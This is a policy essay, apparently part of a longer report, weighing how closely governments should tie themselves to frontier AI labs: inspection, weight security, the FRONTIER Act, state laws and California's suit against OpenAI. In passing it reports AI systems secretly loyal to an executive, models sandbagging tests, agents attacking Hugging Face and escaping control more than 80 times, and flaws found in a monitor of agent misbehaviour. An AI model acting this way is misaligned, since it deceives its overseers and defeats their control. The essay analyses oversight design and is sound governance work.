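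A power over internal training would matter because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes two such dangers. An AI system that secretly pursues its own goals could interfere with the research it is helping to do, and a company could use its best models to gather power without outsiders noticing. The primer also examines more than 20 passed and proposed American and European legal texts, and finds that in most of them "deploy" could be read to cover internal use. Some governments may therefore need fewer new laws than they think.

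Stix and colleagues want companies to tell government agencies about advanced models before using them internally, and to make emergency plans with governments. They suggest that companies could do this in exchange for energy and better security. Such an exchange might get information out of reluctant companies, but it would also create the mutual dependence that people who raise the fusion objection warn about. A lab that gets its electricity and protection from the government has a strong reason not to offend it. A legal duty to report would produce the same information without the government having to provide energy or security in return.

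### How integration could make a coup easier

The main argument against integration is that it could put the best AI in the hands of very few people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, examine how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in a democracy. They identify three things that would make this easier:

- AI systems that openly obey one leader could replace soldiers and civil servants.
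- AI systems could be secretly loyal to someone, most likely an executive at the project that built them, and could pass this loyalty on to the models they help to train.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

Aschenbrenner relied on generals to refuse illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues agree that people's reluctance to follow such orders has always been a crucial check on power, but a leader with an army of obedient machines doesn't need the generals. So Aschenbrenner's safeguard could fail at about the time AI becomes powerful enough to justify the project. The safeguard would last longer if the law kept people in charge of weapons. Aschenbrenner also suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, since even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project.

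Davidson and colleagues see two further problems with a single project: no outsider would have the expertise to check its models for secret loyalties, and the government and the military would depend on one supplier.

Faster progress would make exclusive access more dangerous. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimated 40 percent chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months. At that pace, the 30 days of early access that the US government can get to a model would be worth about nine months of progress at recent rates.

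Davidson and colleagues think a company's chief executive could stage such a coup too. They want governments to oversee frontier projects more closely and buy military AI from several suppliers, rather than stay away from the labs. They would accept a single project if it were necessary to reduce other risks. The dangers they describe depend on AI far more advanced than the models of April 2025.

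A merger of labs might reduce the risk of theft. Suppose that each of three similar labs has a 10 percent chance of having its model weights stolen by a foreign state in a given year. (The numbers in this paragraph are invented, and the labs' chances are assumed to be independent.) The chance of at least one lab losing its weights is about 27 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single lab with the same security. But a merger would also remove the rivals that might detect that somebody had made a lab's model secretly loyal. If each of two rivals had a 30 percent chance of detecting this, the chance that at least one of them would is 51 percent.

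The three labs could also stay separate and improve their security. If each cut its risk of theft to about 3.5 percent, the chance of at least one theft would be roughly 10 percent, the same as for the single lab, and the rivals could still check each other. The need for a merger therefore depends largely on whether the state can help protect several private labs.

### The least tie that each safety task needs

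Close ties between a government and a lab can take four quite different forms:

- **Sharing information:** The company sends reports or lets officials test a model, and the government warns the company of threats.
- **Resident inspection:** Outsiders work inside the company and can see roughly what its employees see, but the company still makes the decisions.
- **Joint operation:** Government and company staff do a job together, such as guarding a data centre.
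- **Ownership or command:** The government owns the company or directs its work.

A law can require a company to share information or admit inspectors, so the state need not depend on the company's goodwill for either. Joint operation is riskier, because after a few years neither side may be able to do the job alone. It therefore makes sense to choose the loosest tie that is enough for each task.

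| Safety task | Least tie that would probably do | What could make a closer tie necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related testing | Sharing information | The model hides its abilities during tests |
| Oversight of internal use | Resident inspection | AI does research faster than inspectors can follow |
| Emergency halt | Sharing information for public models, resident inspection for internal ones | The company disobeys the order |
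| Weight security | Joint operation of security only | The company's own leaders can't be trusted with the weights |

Weapons-related testing needs the weakest ties between the state and labs. Officials with classified knowledge can run their own tests if the developer gives them a version of the model without safeguards. They can then tell the developer which dangers they found without revealing the test questions. CAISI already tests models without running any part of a lab. But if a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, officials may also have to see how the developer trained it.

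Internal use is harder to oversee from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model. A written report can describe these procedures, but someone, not necessarily an official, has to be there to see whether staff follow them. If AI research becomes too fast for inspectors to follow, Amodei's waiting period would give them time to catch up without closer ties between the state and the labs.

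To halt a model in an emergency, a government needs legal power more than close ties to the lab, just as a court can close a factory without knowing how to run it. The June restrictions showed that the US government could get a public model withdrawn without owning the company, and anyone could check whether the model was still available. They also showed that a government acting quickly may explain little. The Cairo Review reports that officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards but gave no evidence or specifics, while Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited.

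Outsiders cannot easily see whether a company has stopped training a model, so a government would need inspectors in every lab to enforce a halt on training across the industry. Those inspectors would also answer much of Aschenbrenner's point about speed, because they could tell officials about a warning sign on the day it appears. Companies could try to agree on a slowdown among themselves, but Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

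The case for integration is most convincing for weight security. Companies can do part of the work themselves. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. But a company doesn't have an intelligence agency's knowledge of foreign spies, and it can't give its data centres military protection. Government staff would probably have to work alongside the company's security staff.

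A government that handled security at the labs would not have to run the research as well. Aschenbrenner's own comparison was with Boeing, which has remained a private company while building bombers for the military and airliners for commercial customers. Still, it may be difficult to confine the government to security, because officials who decide which researchers can access the model weights also influence who does the research.

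Tight security can also leave fewer people with access to the best models, which is what Davidson and colleagues fear. They recommend security that holds even against a company's senior executives, and want several independent groups to be able to use the models. These goals are compatible, because people can use a model without a copy of its weights. Officials who help guard the weights would need to face the same restrictions as the executives.

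Even in this limited form, joint security would make a lab depend on the government for protection, and the government would have invested staff and secrets in the lab. Of the four tasks, only this one seems to require some of the mutual dependence that leads to fusion.

### Outside inspectors at OpenAI and Anthropic

There is already some evidence about resident inspection by people who don't work for the state. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, stress-tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two could read OpenAI's internal code, the monitor's instructions and internal documents, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several previously unknown weaknesses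 in the system and described them to OpenAI in a 61-page internal report.

OpenAI has since said that it fixed all the faults that affected its production safeguards, though METR had not checked this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). OpenAI was already changing the system when the exercise began, so the review did not necessarily cause every later improvement. But the review, which two people carried out in three weeks with no government official present, is good evidence that outsiders with deep access can find faults and get a company to act on them.

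METR also helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Two of its staff and a Redwood Research contractor worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR said OpenAI had not removed anything important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in its account.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company did this because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the material would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, but evaluators can see it and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

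OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but has not kept its chief executive's September promise of employee-level access. METR's first assessment of how OpenAI's models behave, for example, covers only one large training run.

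Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An inspector independent of the state may therefore still come to share the industry's outlook.

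Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks, but a public authority backs those supervisors. METR knows enough to act as a check, but its independence is open to dispute and it can't stop anything. Gyges's criticism is strongest on METR's lack of power, but METR's findings are just as useful to a regulator that can act on them.

Amodei's November plan would give the government that power. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Democrats will try to regulate AI but that the Trump administration will veto whatever they pass.

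## Ways to keep regulators at arm's length

A law that lets officials block a model must also specify who appoints those officials, who pays the inspectors and who else can sue the company. The constructive reply to the objection is that these choices largely determine whether regulation leads to fusion. If this is right, premise 5 attributes the effects of badly designed regulation to regulation in general.

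A regulator is at arm's length from a company if it does not buy from, promote or own the company, and does not take instructions from anyone with a stake in it. Few regulators fully meet this standard, but several arrangements could bring them closer to it.

| Arrangement | Premise it is meant to break | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate promoter and regulator | 3: a dependent state will not act | The enforcer loses nothing when the company does |
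| Civilian oversight agency | 3 | Officials who don't need the models for defence or spying make the decisions |
| Duties fixed in public law | 1: companies control access and expertise | Companies can't withhold information |
| Assessors that developers don't pay | 1 | The state gets expert advice from someone else |
| Cooling-off periods | 3 | Officials gain less from leniency |
| Legal rights for public-interest groups | 4: outsiders lose control | Outsiders see what the regulator sees, and can sue |
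| Competing private regulators | 1 | Private bodies supply the expertise |
| Enforcement by a second government | 3 and 4 | A government that doesn't need the company can act |

### The division of the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission the job of both promoting civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. The commission also made nuclear weapons. In 1972, scientists from its own laboratories testified that it had dismissed their doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems. Two years later, Congress voted to split the commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and the promotional work went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

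In March 1979 the NRC showed that it could act against the industry by ordering five reactors to shut because of an error in calculating whether their pipes would withstand an earthquake. But in 1987 a House subcommittee accused it of failing to keep an arm's-length relationship with the industry, and critics later had a better example in the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks there and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money, though the NRC's chairman disputed this.

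The delay at Davis-Besse saved money for the plant's owner, not the government, so it looks more like regulatory capture than fusion. Separating the two jobs removes an official reason to protect a company but doesn't stop officials from sympathising with it. A later government can also weaken the separation. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to give weight to the economic and security benefits of nuclear power, and the next month he dismissed one of its commissioners.

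American AI policy has not yet made this separation. CAISI tests models but also defends the industry against foreign rules, and it belongs to a department that owns shares in Intel. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require testing before release but assign it to the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's role of promoting nuclear energy. It also makes nuclear weapons and uses AI in its laboratories, so it might want to use some of the models it tested.

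### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a civilian overseer in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write rules for frontier developers after public consultation, receive incident reports and license outside assessors.

Under the proposal described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the Commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident. A first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to send Congress each order within three days and justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. No other federal official, including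 the president, could restrict a model on this ground. Under these rules, the government could still have acted quickly against Anthropic's models in June, but if it had cited catastrophic risk, it would have had to explain its decision within days.

The overseer would be civilian but not very independent. The secretary alone would appoint the under secretary, without Senate confirmation, and could ignore the under secretary's advice on emergency orders. The secretary also promotes American industry. The bill provides neither fixed terms nor a role for the legislature in appointments, two of the protections that Edwards and Waverman counted in their study of telephone regulators.

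The bill also treats a model as safe enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If officials count a model's usefulness to the government as a benefit, the law itself will raise *w*, the weight an enforcer gives to the state's loss, above zero. Because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, the bill would also do little about the government's own dangerous uses of a model.

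LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee in September. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the Act before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Smith thinks the midterm elections could bring a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

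### State laws with fixed duties

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Developers can't opt out of these laws, whereas they can withdraw from an agreement with CAISI if they dislike the results. The laws are also public, unlike the White House's framework for reviewing models.

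The weak point is that developers write many of the rules the law then holds them to. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes this criticism of a federal plan that OpenAI based on the three state laws. Under the plan, each developer would write its own framework, report on its own models and decide what to redact. An audit of whether a developer followed its framework wouldn't reveal that the framework was weak. Khan suggests that the law should specify what reports must contain and a regulator should receive an unredacted copy. The FRONTIER Act would do much of this.

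The fines are small too. A first violation of the RAISE Act costs at most $1 million, which Anthropic took in as revenue in less than 40 minutes at the rate it reported in February. The FRONTIER Act would allow larger fines, of $1 million for each day of a violation. Over a year, that would come to about 2.6 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at that rate.

### Assessors that developers don't pay

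Under the White House Accord, companies choose and pay their own auditors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution, suggests that this matters a good deal. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. Pollution is also easier to measure than a model's safety, so the result may not carry over to AI audits.

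The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies a similar idea to Executive Order 14409, which lets the NSA director both set the threshold and apply it. The paper proposes assessments by federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The paper acknowledges that adding another assessor would take time and money, but argues that the centres already have the staff and secure buildings.

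These centres would be independent of the labs, but the Defense Department would choose them, and it uses the labs' models. A centre that wanted another defence contract might hesitate to fail a model the department relied on. The proposal would therefore reduce the state's need for the companies' expertise, as premise 1 requires, but would do less to reduce its reluctance to lose their products.

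The FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers hire their own assessors, but assessors would first have to show the under secretary that they are independent of the AI industry. At least every six months, an assessor would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad result, as Boeing's representatives apparently did with the test pilot's slow reaction. But the bill would protect assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove one reason for them to be strict.

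Khan points out that with only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. A smaller change to the bill would let the under secretary assign the assessors and pay them from a compulsory fee, as in Gujarat.

### Cooling-off periods

In the United States, a senior bank examiner who oversaw a bank must wait a year before working for it. This cooling-off period weakens the most obvious incentive for leniency, because the bank can't hire the examiner right away.

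A frontier lab could wait out a one-year ban on hiring former officials, and if the ban covered only one lab, officials could still hope for a job at a rival. A ban on joining any lab would be broader, but it would put off the specialists whom CAISI struggles to recruit. A year away from frontier models sets a researcher back more than a year away from banking sets back a banker, because AI changes so quickly.

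The government could pay departing staff while they wait to join industry. If ten testers left CAISI in one year and each received $200,000, the cost would be $2 million, a fifth of its annual budget. A larger agency could seemingly afford that, but CAISI might do more good by spending the money on higher salaries for the people who stay.

### Public-interest groups at the table

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite took the worry behind the objection seriously long before frontier AI. In *Tripartism* (1991), they argued that the conditions that help a regulator and a company cooperate, such as dealing with each other again and again, also encourage capture and corruption. But they didn't want to give up the benefits of cooperation. Their solution was to add a public-interest group with three rights:

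- to see all the information the regulator has
- to take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company
- to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator

If the regulator let a company off, the group could bring the case itself. Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that companies might capture the group, so they wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

Since 1970, American environmental law has included a version of the third right by letting citizens sue polluters who break certain rules. Citizens generally don't get the other two rights, which might matter more for AI. Protect Democracy had to sue just to get a list of the documents behind the White House framework. A group with access to the regulator's information would have read those documents months earlier.

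Secrecy is also the main difficulty, because each person who sees the flaws in a hacking model could leak them. The government could give a few representatives security clearances, but it could also revoke the clearance of anyone who became inconvenient. Some groups might share the labs' outlook, and others might be hostile enough to block sensible compromises. The FRONTIER Act would give public-interest groups almost none of these rights. Only federal and state attorneys general could sue developers for penalties, and the assessors' reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, although developers would have to publish redacted versions.

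### Competing private regulators

Another way to get expertise is to let private bodies do most of the regulating. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods.

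*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes private bodies that set standards for AI developers, who could choose whether to join. A developer that met a body's standards would get protection from lawsuits over harm caused by its customers' misuse of its models. Ball would rather try several approaches at once than rely on a central government regulator, which he thinks would adapt too slowly. Private bodies could also help labs share safety information, since sharing it directly might break antitrust law. These bodies could probably pay specialists more than CAISI can.

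The obvious objection is that companies will look for a lenient regulator. Something like this has happened in American banking, where a bank can change its supervisor by changing its charter, and some supervisors depend on fees from the banks they oversee. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide nearly failed within a year, and Congress later abolished the office.

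Both plans address this by having the government license the private regulators, with the power to withdraw a licence. But officials would have to recognise leniency before a disaster, which takes some of the expertise that the private bodies were supposed to provide. Safety records would be a poor guide, because a lenient regulator's could easily look as good as a strict one's. Suppose a strict regulator's clients had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lenient regulator's clients had a 3 percent chance. After five years, the strict regulator would have about a 95 percent chance of a clean record, and the lenient one about 86 percent.

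An advantage of Ball's plan is that a developer that stayed out would still face ordinary lawsuits. But the protection it offers developers that join needs care, because a lenient private body could remove the check that lawsuits already provide.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He brought the case under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

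The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. It said it had strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Attorney General Rob Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

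OpenAI was cooperating with the federal government at the time, supplying models for classified military systems and signing the White House Accord on 29 September. California served the company with a subpoena that same day (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered California's subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. It also admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California's legal powers therefore produced some information, but less than the state had demanded.

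The suit is good evidence that one government's dependence on a company need not restrain another. If a court order delayed OpenAI's next model, the Pentagon might suffer, but California has little reason to take that into account. Boone reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT. Florida, which has a Republican attorney general, says it filed the first such suit by a state (Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

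States have their own reasons for leniency, especially California, where many AI companies employ people and pay taxes. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues studied American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining. Federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings about twice as often, partly because state supervisors gave more weight to the local economy. Because a second government may be more lenient than the first, the protection comes from having several. If each of ten states independently had a one-in-five chance of acting against a serious violation, the chance that at least one would act would be about 89 percent.

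### What a federal override would change

Companies understandably dislike this arrangement, because ten enforcers can make ten different demands. Rep. Obernolte's office presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. Its sponsors say this provision is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

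Some earlier proposals went further. A June draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In November 2025, the California Department of Justice announced that 36 state attorneys general opposed an override in that year's defence bill (*Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). If EPIC is right, an override would have to come from Congress.

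California's suit would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because the bill exempts generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers. The remedy is less certain to survive. If the judge ordered OpenAI to hire an outside auditor or disclose every incident, OpenAI could argue that the order imposed the kind of duty the bill forbids.

The bill would let state attorneys general receive federal incident reports and sue developers for violating the federal law. But once the US attorney general sued a developer over a violation, no state could start its own case against that developer over the same violation, and any existing state cases would have to stop. Those cases could resume only if the federal one ended without a binding decision on the merits. The US attorney general answers to the president, whose military uses the models. A federal government that wanted to protect a supplier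 could therefore sue first and settle cheaply.

Timing could also leave a gap in oversight. Khan warns against overriding state laws before their federal replacement works. The FRONTIER Act sets no delay for its override of state laws, but it would give developers up to a year to publish their frameworks and longer to hire a licensed assessor.

Congress could give developers a single set of rules and still let states help enforce them. It could delay overriding state rules until the federal duties took effect, and let a state's case continue alongside a federal one. Developers would still face several possible plaintiffs, all enforcing the same law.
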